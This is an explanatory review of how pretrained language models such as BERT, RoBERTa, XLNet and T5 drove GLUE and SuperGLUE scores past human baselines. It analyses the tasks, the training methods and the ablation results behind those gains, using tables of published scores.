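In **XLNet** (June 2019), Yang, Dai and colleagues objected that BERT predicts each hidden word separately. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts "York" from "is a city" alone. XLNet predicts the words one after another in a random order, so it can predict "New" first and then use it to predict "York". The words keep their true positions in the sentence. Over many random orders, the model uses context from both sides of each word, without a mask symbol.

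**RoBERTa** (July 2019) kept BERT's architecture and its task of predicting hidden words but changed the training procedure. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped next-sentence prediction, chose new words to hide each time a passage came up, and used ten times as much text. They also raised the batch size from 256 sequences to about 8,000. Over 500,000 steps, RoBERTa processed 16 times as many sequences as BERT.

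| Model | What it predicts in pretraining | Weights | Text | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | the next token | 117 million | 5GB | 1 month on 8 GPUs |
| BERT Base | hidden tokens; whether two passages belong together | 110 million | 16GB | 4 days on 16 TPU chips |
| BERT Large | the same | 340 million | 16GB | 4 days on 64 TPU chips |
| XLNet Large | tokens in a random order | about as many as BERT Large | 158GB | 5.5 days on 512 TPU chips |
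| RoBERTa | hidden tokens | 355 million | 160GB | about 1 day per 100,000 steps on 1,024 GPUs |

From GPT to RoBERTa, a period of 13 months, the amount of text grew about 32-fold and the number of weights only tripled.

**ALBERT** (September 2019) uses the same weights in every layer, which greatly reduces their number. Bowman's *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* describes it as a more efficient use of weights combined with a bigger model. The model is bigger because its vectors have 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, compared with 1,024 in BERT Large. Yang and colleagues left ALBERT out of their comparisons because the wider vectors need much more computation.

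**T5** (October 2019) treats every task as text generation, so it needs no special output layer. For an entailment pair, it outputs the word "entailment". Its largest version had 11 billion weights, and Bowman identifies this size and the joint training on many labelled tasks as its main changes.

ELECTRA (2020) uses a small second network to replace some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives. The main network then classifies every word as original or replaced. It therefore learns from all the words in a passage, whereas BERT predicts only 15% of them.

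**DeBERTa** (June 2020), from Microsoft, keeps separate vectors for a word's content and its position, which BERT adds together at the input. It computes attention weights by comparing content with content and content with position. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

OpenAI took a different direction from BERT's successors. It kept GPT's left-to-right objective, made the network much larger and tried to do without fine-tuning.

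There were signs in 2018 that GPT might be able to do some tasks without being trained on them. Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end of each sentence in SST-2, a set of film reviews, and checked whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 91.3% after fine-tuning. On question answering, GPT did worse than a simple baseline in the same kind of test.

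OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019), which had 1.5 billion weights, on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) explains why OpenAI wanted an alternative to training one model on many labelled tasks. It counts each task, with its dataset and training objective, as a single training example. Systems at the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, so this kind of training might need as many tasks, which would be very difficult to create. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a set of conversations that consist of questions about a passage. The model used none of CoQA's more than 127,000 training examples. It received the passage and the conversation so far, and continued the text with an answer. The paper reports an F1 of 55, which equalled or beat three of four baseline systems.

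GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as GPT. Its main method was few-shot prompting, in which the input includes a few worked examples. For entailment, the prompt might contain several pairs of texts, each followed by its correct label, and then a new pair without a label. The network estimates how likely each possible label is to come next, and the most likely one is its answer. Its weights don't change, so the examples affect only that prediction.

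On SuperGLUE, OpenAI gave GPT-3 32 examples for each task. Even CommitmentBank, the smallest task, has 250 training examples, and fine-tuning updates a model's weights using all of them.

Few-shot prompting changes what a benchmark score measures. A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what the network learned in pretraining and what it then learned from the benchmark's training set. If that set contains annotation artifacts, meaning accidental patterns that predict the labels, fine-tuning can teach the network to use them. Such patterns are much harder to learn from 32 examples in a prompt. But a few-shot score also depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples, so a low score may reflect a poor prompt, and the same network might do much better after fine-tuning.

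A few-shot score on a suite comes from one set of weights used for all the tasks, whereas BERT's GLUE score of 80.5 combines the results of eight copies of the network, each fine-tuned for one task. For the ninth task, WNLI, Devlin and colleagues submitted the more common answer every time. GLUE and SuperGLUE accept predictions from any method, so their leaderboards can rank both kinds of system in one list.

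Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, has described the goal as a network that can take on any new task with "only enough training data to define the possible outputs". Few-shot prompting comes much closer to this than fine-tuning on MNLI's 393,000 examples. He thought few-shot benchmarks would probably encourage good pretrained networks but might not match the conditions that researchers care about. A hospital or company that needs a text classifier can often label a few thousand examples, so the score after fine-tuning is more useful to it.

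## How quickly did GLUE and SuperGLUE saturate?

Fine-tuned pretrained models passed the human baseline on GLUE about 15 months after its launch, and on SuperGLUE about 20 months after its launch. By that measure SuperGLUE lasted longer, as its designers intended, but most of its gap to the human baseline closed sooner than GLUE's did. T5 had closed 95% of SuperGLUE's gap within five months of launch, and the remaining 5% took another 15 months.

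### GLUE's record scores

The table lists the top GLUE scores in order, with the share of the 17.1-point launch gap that each had closed. Systems without a recorded leaderboard date are dated by their release month.

| Date | System | GLUE score | Months since launch | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | best system at launch, with ELMo | 70.0 | 0 | 0% |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 2 | 16% |
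| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 6 | 61% |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 | 13 | 81% |
| early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 15 | 108% |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | 15 | 108% |
| September 2019 | ALBERT | 89.4 | 17 | 113% |
| October 2019 | T5 | 90.3 | 18 | 119% |
| early January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 | 33 | 122% |
| January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 | 45 | 125% |

MT-DNN is a version of BERT that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on several tasks together. Vega v1 is a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company JD. Its score comes from *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*.

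The scores rose by 18.4 points in the first 15 months, or about 1.2 points a month. Over the next 30 months they rose by 2.9 points, or 0.1 points a month. Nangia and Bowman measured a human baseline of 87.1 in May 2019, near the end of the fast period. The best system was then 3.2 points below it, and XLNet passed it about six weeks later.

Nangia and Bowman give BERT a GLUE score of 80.5, while Wang and colleagues give 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper. The GLUE organisers released a revised test set for QNLI, the task of matching questions to Wikipedia sentences, but BERT did 1.6 points better on it. That would raise its average by about 0.2, so the revision doesn't explain the lower figure. With either score, BERT had closed about 60% of the gap.

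The choice of starting score makes more difference. The 70.0 is the score of a recurrent network with ELMo vectors that the GLUE team trained on all the tasks together. The SuperGLUE paper instead compares BERT with a similar network that the team trained separately for each task, which scored 66.5. Measured from 66.5, the gap is 20.6 points, and BERT closed 68% of it. GPT's share rises from 16% to 31%.

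### The tasks behind the average

The GLUE average rose fairly steadily, but a different task contributed most at each stage. This table gives the scores of four systems and the human annotators on each task. For tasks with two metrics, the score is their average.

| Task | Best system at launch | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 | T5, October 2019 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptable English) | 33.6 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 66.4 |
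| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| MRPC (news paraphrases) | 81.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 73.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 73.7 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 70.0 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 79.8 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 91.2 |
| RTE (entailment) | 58.9 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
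| WNLI (pronouns) | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 94.5 | 95.9 |

Between GLUE's launch and BERT, the average score rose 10.5 points. CoLA, which tests whether sentences are acceptable English, contributed 3.0 of those points, more than any other task. The launch systems that only trained a classifier on frozen sentence vectors had scored between 0 and 7.7 on CoLA. A network trained to predict words in billions of words of text has probably also learned a good deal about which sentences are acceptable.

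The average GLUE score rose 3.4 points from BERT to MT-DNN, and half of that gain came from RTE. RTE has few training examples, but MT-DNN also learned from the much larger MNLI, which tests the same skill. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI before RTE, its RTE score rose from 71.6 to 79.0.

Wang and colleagues report that RTE scores rose from near chance, about 56%, to 86.3% by July 2019. They present RTE as one of the tasks that gained most from transfer learning, the reuse of what a network has learned elsewhere. Some of that learning came from human labels in a larger entailment dataset, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of unlabelled text alone. RoBERTa's team also started from a network fine-tuned on MNLI, and scored 88.2 on RTE.

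The average GLUE score rose 6.4 points from MT-DNN in May 2019 to T5 in October. Of those points, 3.3 came from WNLI, a task on which no system had previously made progress.

### How WNLI went from 65% to 90%

In one WNLI example, the system must decide whether "Joan was hungry" follows from "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry". No system in the original GLUE paper did better on WNLI than always giving the more common answer, so Wang and colleagues entered that answer for all of them, which is why they all have the same score, 65.1.

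The training set is tiny, and the development set often repeats a sentence from it with the opposite label, so a network that memorises the training examples does much worse than chance on the development set. Devlin and colleagues called the set "problematic", and Nangia and Bowman found that several other papers also blamed the task. But Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers got 95.9% of the answers right, one of the highest human scores in the suite.

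Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, were the first to beat 65.1. They turned each example back into the kind of problem that BERT had already practised in pretraining, which is filling in a hidden word:

1. The program compares "Joan was hungry" with the full sentence, finds the matching words "was hungry", and so identifies "she" as the pronoun.
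2. It replaces the pronoun with BERT's mask symbol.
3. It collects the other nouns in the sentence, here "Jane" and "candy", as alternatives to "Joan".
4. BERT estimates the probability of each noun in the masked position. If "Joan" is the most likely, the answer is "yes".

The new format achieved almost nothing by itself. BERT got 65.8%, one more correct answer on the 146 test examples than always guessing the most common answer would get. The improvement came from fine-tuning on other pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues used 1,322 sentences that other researchers had written in 2012, similar to Winograd problems but easier, and a collection they generated automatically from Wikipedia. A program looked for sentences that contain the same noun twice, hid the second occurrence and offered the other nouns as wrong answers. This gave about 130 million examples, of which they used 2.4 million.

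For each training sentence s with a correct noun c₁ and a wrong noun c₂, they minimised this loss:

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

The first part rewards a high probability for the right noun. The second adds a penalty unless the right noun is ahead of the wrong one by at least a margin β. The main run used α = 20 and β = 0.2. If BERT gives the right noun a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.3, the margin is large enough to avoid the penalty, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If both have a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 20 × 0.2 = 4, and the loss is 4.9.

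| BERT Large in the new format | WNLI accuracy | Correct answers out of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| without extra training | 65.8% | 96 |
| with the Wikipedia examples | 71.2% | 104 |
| with the 2012 examples | 71.9% | 105 |
| with both | 74.7% | 109 |

Differences of a few answers could be luck, and Kocijan and colleagues left testing whether the effect of the Wikipedia data was statistically significant for later work. On the 273 original Winograd problems, the Wikipedia data made no difference when used alone. The 2012 examples helped all three networks they tried, which is stronger evidence for this part of the method.

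Other teams quickly adopted the approach. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) lists later results of 83.6% for BERT with a Wikipedia dataset restricted to personal names, and 89.0% for an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. XLNet reached 90.4% by July 2019. RoBERTa got 89.0% with a similar loss, although the method discarded over half of the training examples because it could use only those whose answer was "yes". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that WNLI came into common use only after Kocijan and colleagues found the new format.

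The Wang group's SuperGLUE paper describes the method as heuristic data augmentation, in which a program generates extra training examples by rule. This is accurate but incomplete, because the early 65.1% scores had two causes. The format kept BERT from using what it had learned in pretraining, and there were too few examples to make up for that. A score can therefore stay flat for a year and then rise by 25 points within weeks without a comparable change in the pretrained networks.

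### Did GLUE's average depend on WNLI?

GLUE weights its tasks equally, so the sudden rise on WNLI strongly affected when the average passed the human baseline of 87.1. If XLNet had submitted the majority answer for WNLI, as BERT did, its average would have been 85.6. With the same change, even T5 would have scored only 87.0.

Machines caught up with the annotators even without the pronoun trick. If WNLI is dropped, the annotators average 85.9 on the remaining eight tasks. MT-DNN averaged 86.2 on those tasks in May 2019, level with the annotators or slightly ahead, six weeks before XLNet passed them on the nine-task average. Including WNLI first delayed the crossing of the human baseline and then made the rise just before it look steeper. MT-DNN's nine-task average went from 83.9 in May to 87.6 in late July, and 2.7 of those 3.7 points came from WNLI.

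A change of method on QNLI contributed less. Instead of judging each candidate sentence separately, the top entries of mid-2019 compared several candidates for the same question and picked one. According to Liu and colleagues, this greatly simplifies the task and makes the scores incomparable with BERT's. RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the development set when it judged each sentence separately, and 98.9 on the test set with the comparison method. If the whole difference came from the method, it added about half a point to the GLUE average. XLNet was 1.3 points above the baseline, so it would have passed it even without the change.

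XLNet was ahead of the annotators on only four of the nine tasks when its average passed theirs. By October 2019, T5 was ahead on five and at most 1.4 points behind on the others. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* announced that its T-NLRv5 model was the first to match people on RTE and MNLI, scoring 92.5 against 92.4 on MNLI. Vega v1's developers claimed in January 2022 to be the first to beat the human scores on SST-2 and WNLI. Models were therefore still passing human scores on individual tasks about two and a half years after XLNet passed the human average.

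### SuperGLUE's record scores

SuperGLUE's human baseline is 89.8 and its launch gap is 18.3 points.

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score | Months since launch | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT with extra labelled data | 71.5 | 0 | 0% |
| by October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | 5 or fewer | 72% |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | 5 | 95% |
| early January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.3 | 20 | 103% |
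| February 2022 | ST-MoE | 91.2 | 33 | 108% |
| late 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 | 41 to 43 | 108% |

The top score on SuperGLUE rose 19.8 points, 17.4 of them in the first five months. GLUE's top score had closed 61% of its gap to the human baseline after six months, so SuperGLUE's early rise was faster, both in points and as a share of the gap. GLUE reached its human baseline sooner, in 15 months compared with 20 for SuperGLUE, but that difference depends heavily on the last 0.9 points on SuperGLUE, which T5 missed and which took until January 2021 to gain.

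Microsoft's DeBERTa and a Google system called T5 + Meena passed the SuperGLUE human baseline at about the same time, and VentureBeat reported in January 2021 that they were the first to do so. Google had not yet explained how it improved on T5. Microsoft reported a score of 89.9 for a single DeBERTa model and 90.3 for an ensemble.

The single model beat the human baseline by 0.1 points. SuperGLUE's pronoun task, WSC, has 146 test examples and counts for an eighth of the score, so one more correct answer there adds 0.09 points. The date when a single model first passed the human baseline therefore depended on about one WSC answer.

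The figures for ST-MoE and Vega v2 are less certain because they come from Codesota, a website that collects benchmark results and wrongly includes BERT's GLUE score of 80.5 in its SuperGLUE history. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a leaderboard with the same order, Vega v2 first and ST-MoE second. OpenCodePapers' ranking *natural language inference on rte* dates the ST-MoE paper to February 2022 and the Vega v2 paper to December 2022, while Codesota dates Vega v2's submission to October. T5's score also varies by source. Codesota gives 89.3, which matches the average of T5's published task scores and would mean that T5 closed 97% of the gap.

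### Why SuperGLUE's gap closed so fast

The SuperGLUE team had filtered its tasks against BERT, so the tasks reflected BERT's particular weaknesses. A later network of about the same general ability would have somewhat different weaknesses and could therefore be expected to do better than BERT on these tasks.

The launch score was also lower than what researchers could already achieve. Wang and colleagues deliberately used the simplest possible setup on top of BERT and left multi-task learning to others, although MT-DNN, a multi-task model, was already ahead of BERT on GLUE. They also listed better results that other teams had published by May 2019 on five of the eight tasks, including 84.4 on COPA, where their own system got 73.8. Substituting those five results raises the average from 71.5 to 73.8.

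WSC lowered the starting score further. The best SuperGLUE system at launch got 64.3% on this task, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, while people got 100%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and the lack of extra training data. Within two months, XLNet had reached 90.4% on WNLI, GLUE's version of the same kind of problem. If WSC had started at 90.4%, the average starting score would have been about 77, and the gap to human performance about 13 points instead of 18. T5 would still have closed 93% of that gap by October.

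So a weak starting point explains part of the gain in points, but not the shape of the curve. Even measured from the stronger starting score, T5 gained 12 points in a few months.

The scores by task show where the points came from. For the three tasks with two metrics, the table uses F1.

| Task | Best system at launch | T5, October 2019 | Vega v2, 2022 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 79.0 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
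| CommitmentBank (entailment) | 84.7 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 95.8 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.8 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 70.0 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 81.8 |
| ReCoRD (news stories) | 72.0 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 79.0 | 92.5 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC (word senses) | 69.5 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 64.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

T5 beat the human annotators on three tasks and trailed them on five. Its average came so close to theirs because of MultiRC, where it led by about 9 points on the mean of the task's two metrics. The annotators did poorly on the stricter metric, which requires every answer to a question to be right, scoring 51.9 to T5's 63.3. On the other seven tasks, the annotators were still ahead by 1.9 points on average.

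Three years later, Vega v2 beat people on five tasks. It was two answers short of a perfect score on WSC and three short on COPA. Declerck and colleagues count machines as beating people on six of ten tasks. They include two diagnostic sets that don't enter the average, and one of the best five systems beat people on one of those sets.

WiC is the only task on which a clear gap between systems and the human baseline remained. The gap was one of the smallest at launch, 10.5 points, and the best systems of 2022 were still 2 to 3 points short. Over the same period the gap on WSC, the largest at launch, shrank from 35.7 points to 1.4, so the size of a gap at launch was a poor guide to how long it would last.

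Scores rose more slowly on the diagnostic sets. GLUE includes 1,100 entailment examples that linguistically trained researchers built to test particular skills, such as handling negation and quantifiers. On a correlation score where 1 is perfect, the best launch system got 0.28, the best system of July 2019 got 0.42, and human experts got 0.80. By then, systems had passed the human average on the main tasks but had closed only about a quarter of the gap between the best launch system and human experts on the diagnostic set. SuperGLUE uses a simpler two-way version, on which humans got 0.77 and the best launch system got 0.38. Among the five leading systems of 2022, PaLM did best on this set with 0.73, slightly below the human score. Vega v2, which had the highest average on the benchmark, scored almost exactly zero, about the same as guessing. Entrants gain no ranking points from this set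 and may not try very hard on it.

### What the authors expected

The GLUE team wrote in 2018 that solving the suite was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". That was true of the systems they had tested, none of which scored above 70.0. BERT appeared six months later. The team also expected that training a separate model for each task, with no outside knowledge, would eventually become uncompetitive because several tasks had so few examples. That happened sooner than the low scores in their paper would have led readers to expect.

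By May 2019, Nangia and Bowman knew that GLUE had little room left. They expected more of a challenge from small training sets and tested this by fine-tuning BERT on fewer examples:

| Maximum training examples per task | BERT's GLUE score |
|---|---|
| all | 80.5 |
| 5,000 | 75.8 |
| 1,000 | 70.7 |
| 500 | 68.5 |

When fine-tuned on only 500 examples, BERT did worse than the best system at GLUE's launch had done with the full training data. "Human vs. Muppet" concluded that future benchmarks should focus on learning from less data. SuperGLUE was partly a response to this, and nearly half its tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples.

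The SuperGLUE paper therefore had a reasonable basis for its forecasts. It calls the gaps between BERT and people "challenging to close" and expects real progress to require substantive innovation in areas such as sample-efficient, multi-task and self-supervised learning. It also expects the remaining gap on RTE to be difficult to close, but machines went from 7.3 points behind people in July 2019 to 0.8 behind by October. On WNLI it expects the last 5 or 6 points to be relatively difficult, but T5 reduced the gap to 1.4 points in the same three months.

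The forecast was more accurate about which gaps would last than about how long the average gap would take to close. Wang and colleagues singled out WSC and COPA because people scored 100 on both, and no system in the leaderboard that Declerck and colleagues reproduced had reached 100 on either. But a larger network that had also been trained on many labelled tasks closed the rest of the gap. Whether that counts as the innovation Wang and colleagues had in mind depends on how one separates new methods from more computation.

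In a talk in November 2019, six months after SuperGLUE's launch, Bowman said that it didn't seem possible to build another GLUE-style benchmark soon. He asked whether researchers' ability to build models was improving faster than their ability to build hard tests. He didn't think language understanding was solved, because T5 was still 6 points behind people on the Winograd problems and 10 points behind on the diagnostic set. He raised the option of building large datasets of hard examples on which people score above 99%, which he thought was doable but slow, expensive and risky.

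When DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021, Bowman told VentureBeat that the benchmark could probably detect little further progress. No successor was planned, at least in the near term. Microsoft wrote that DeBERTa was by no means at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration.

### Scores without fine-tuning

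All the record scores above come from fine-tuned systems. Prompting produced much lower scores. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE with few-shot prompting. A fine-tuned BERT had scored 69.0 and T5 88.9.

GPT-3's average of 71.8 was thus almost the same as the best score at SuperGLUE's launch a year earlier, although GPT-3 was about 500 times the size of BERT. On WiC it was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. The fine-tuned models had an advantage, since they learned from up to 101,000 labelled examples per task and GPT-3 from 32. Its average was impressive for a pretrained network given so little instruction, but would have closed just 2% of the launch gap.

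Prompted systems trailed fine-tuned ones for some time. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues collected published scores for ChatGPT with no examples in its prompt and compared them with those of the top five fine-tuned systems.

| Task | ChatGPT, no examples | Range of the top five | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.8 | 90.5–92.4 | 89.0 |
| CommitmentBank | 89.3 | 94.4–98.6 | 95.8 |
| COPA | 58.0 | 97.4–99.4 | 100.0 |
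| RTE | 85.2 | 92.6–96.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 64.6 | 77.1–77.7 | 80.0 |

The COPA score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The low score may reflect the prompt's wording as much as the model's ability. These scores are for an early version of ChatGPT and don't apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

### The end of the leaderboards

Declerck and colleagues found that by 2023 the human baseline had dropped to 8th place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. By then the top scores were barely rising. Vega v2 set SuperGLUE's last new record with a score of 91.3, which was 0.1 points above ST-MoE's. Vega v2 has 6 billion weights and ST-MoE has 269 billion, so SuperGLUE could barely distinguish between two models that differed in size by a factor of 45.

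Codesota describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022. The last significant update it records is from October of that year. Developers of leading models such as GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini don't submit results and instead report scores on newer, harder tests. They don't need to compete on a leaderboard whose top entries differ by tenths of a point, and its rules suit teams that fine-tune one network for each task better than companies that sell access to a single model.

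GLUE still has a smaller role in research on encoders, the BERT-like networks that process text without generating any. The developers of ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT from December 2024, included GLUE among their tests. It matters little here that the best scores are above the human baseline, because researchers still need to show that a new encoder of moderate size does at least as well as RoBERTa or DeBERTa after the same fine-tuning.

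## How much of the gain came from pretraining, and how much from scale and tuning?

In October 2019, T5 scored 20.3 points higher on GLUE than the best system at the benchmark's launch. The two systems differ in architecture, pretraining, size and fine-tuning, so the leaderboard can't show how much each change contributed. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one thing at a time. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), by T5's developers at Google, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, reports the largest set of these.

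In "Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer" (2019), Raffel et al. started with a transformer of 220 million weights. They pretrained it to fill in words removed from text, using 34 billion tokens from C4, a 750GB collection of cleaned web text. They then fine-tuned it on each benchmark and repeated the process with one part changed. Most of their scores come from validation sets and leave WNLI out of the GLUE average, so they don't match leaderboard scores exactly.

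### The same model with and without pretraining

In one run, Raffel and colleagues skipped pretraining and trained the network from random weights on the labelled examples alone, for as many steps as fine-tuning normally took.

| Benchmark | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.2 | 83.3 | 17.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 53.0 | 71.4 | 18.3 |
| SQuAD, exact answers | 50.3 | 80.9 | 30.6 |
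| English–Romanian translation | 24.0 | 27.7 | 3.6 |
| English–French translation | 39.8 | 39.8 | under 0.1 |

Over ten repetitions of the pretrained run, scores on the first three benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less, so luck can't explain these gains. Pretraining made no difference to English–French translation, which has a very large training set. It seems to help most where labelled examples are scarce.

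The 17.1-point gain on GLUE is larger than the field's actual improvement, because nobody would choose a network of this size to learn a small task from scratch. Devlin and colleagues averaged the best results from before GPT on eight GLUE tasks and got 74.0, almost 8 points more than T5's network scored without pretraining. BERT Large averaged 82.1 on the same tasks, 8.1 points above the earlier results. Systems from before GPT often used pretrained word vectors, so this smaller gain reflects the step from older kinds of pretraining to BERT's.

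Pretraining also doesn't have to use unlabelled text. In another run, Raffel and colleagues pretrained the network only on labelled data, a mixture of all their benchmark tasks, including translation and summarisation. After fine-tuning, it scored 79.9 on GLUE and 65.4 on SuperGLUE, which is 80% and 67% of the gains from pretraining on unlabelled text. Much of the benefit therefore came from first training on a large amount of other language data, labelled or not. Unlabelled text still did better, and it is far cheaper to collect.

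### How much labelled data did BERT still need?

When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on fewer examples, its scores fell much more on some GLUE tasks than on others. For tasks with two metrics, this table shows the average.

| Task | All examples | At most 5,000 | At most 1,000 | At most 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 86.3 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 80.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
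| CoLA (acceptable English) | 60.5 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 37.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.9 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 92.7 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| GLUE score | 80.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |

The QNLI score fell by only 7 points, perhaps because its sentences, like much of BERT's pretraining text, come from Wikipedia. The MNLI score fell by 24. People do about equally well on MNLI and RTE, but BERT scored 16.2 points lower on RTE, which has far fewer training examples.

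Pretraining greatly reduced the need for labelled data but did not eliminate it. With at most 500 examples per task, BERT averaged 68.9 on the eight tasks other than WNLI. T5's network without pretraining averaged 66.2 on those tasks with about 950,000 examples in total. The comparison is loose because the networks and test data differ, but it suggests how much less labelled data a pretrained network needs.

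On the other hand, BERT scored 12 points higher with the full training sets than with 500 examples, a larger difference than the 10.5 points by which it beat the best launch system. The high scores of 2018 and 2019 therefore depended on large labelled datasets as well as on pretraining. The experiment may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because Nangia and Bowman used BERT's published settings, and three passes through 500 examples in batches of 32 give only about 47 updates. A longer schedule might have done better.

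### Pretraining task and amount of text

Whether T5's network was pretrained at all mattered more than which task it was pretrained on. Without pretraining, it scored 66.2 on GLUE. It scored 73.2 after learning to put shuffled words back in order, 80.7 after learning to continue a passage, and 83.0 after training on a version of BERT's task. Pretraining on variants of BERT's task gave scores between 82.3 and 84.4, and Raffel and colleagues doubted that more work on similar tasks would gain much.

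Devlin and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT Base, keeping the text and the fine-tuning the same. Their development-set scores were:

| Pretraining task | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden words and next-sentence prediction | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| hidden words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| next word, left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |

The left-to-right version is close to GPT but was trained on BERT's larger body of text. It scored 82.1 on MNLI, the same as GPT on the matched part of the test set, so four times as much text and a batch four times as large seem to have added almost nothing on this task. BERT Base's lead over GPT on MNLI probably came mainly from using context on both sides of a word. Two-sided context helped much more on MRPC and SQuAD, by about 9 and 10 points.

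The table also shows a 3.5-point drop on QNLI when next-sentence prediction is removed, but Liu and colleagues found that a network trained without it did as well or slightly better on the tasks they tested. They suspect that Devlin and colleagues removed the task but kept the input format designed for it, in which a sequence may join two unrelated passages. Removing one part of a system and measuring the loss, known as ablation, can mislead if the rest of the system was built around that part.

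The amount of distinct text had a surprisingly small effect. Raffel and colleagues kept the computation constant and reduced the text, so the network went through the same passages many times:

| Distinct tokens | Repetitions | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | none | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 72.0 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 64.8 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 59.3 |

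Pretraining on only 8 million tokens still gave the network 59% of the full GLUE gain and 34% of the full SuperGLUE gain. With 537 million tokens, it got almost all of both gains. Collobert and Weston's group already had more text than that in 2011, so a shortage of text can't have held scores down before 2018, at least for a network of this size. Larger networks may memorise repeated text more easily and need more text.

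The source of the pretraining text could matter more than the quantity. Pretraining on only 20GB of Wikipedia and books raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 73.2. Nearly all of the gain came from MultiRC, where the share of questions with every answer right rose from 26% to 51%. MultiRC takes many of its passages from fiction, so part of a benchmark gain can come from similarity between the pretraining text and the test.

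### Training for longer

RoBERTa is the best test of what more training could do for BERT, since the two share an architecture. Liu and colleagues increased the text and the number of training steps in stages. These are development-set scores for single models:

| Pretraining run | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, as published | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa on BERT's text, 100,000 steps | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
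| with ten times the text | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| with 300,000 steps | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| with 500,000 steps | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

RoBERTa scored 3.6 points higher than BERT on MNLI, and 2.4 of those points came before any new text was added to its training data. Liu and colleagues present this first gain as evidence for their design choices, but the run also used far more computation. It processed about 420 billion tokens, while BERT processed about 43 billion, since 90% of its steps used short sequences. Liu and colleagues' separate tests also point to the extra training. Using a larger batch with the same number of passes through the text changed MNLI accuracy by no more than about half a point, as did choosing new words to hide each time the model saw a passage.

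Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", which complicates claims for newer methods that beat BERT's published score. XLNet got 88.4 on MNLI when trained with BERT's text, batch size and number of steps, so its new pretraining task may have added up to 1.8 points. RoBERTa gained more than that with BERT's original task by training for longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that XLNet and other methods might also improve with more tuning.

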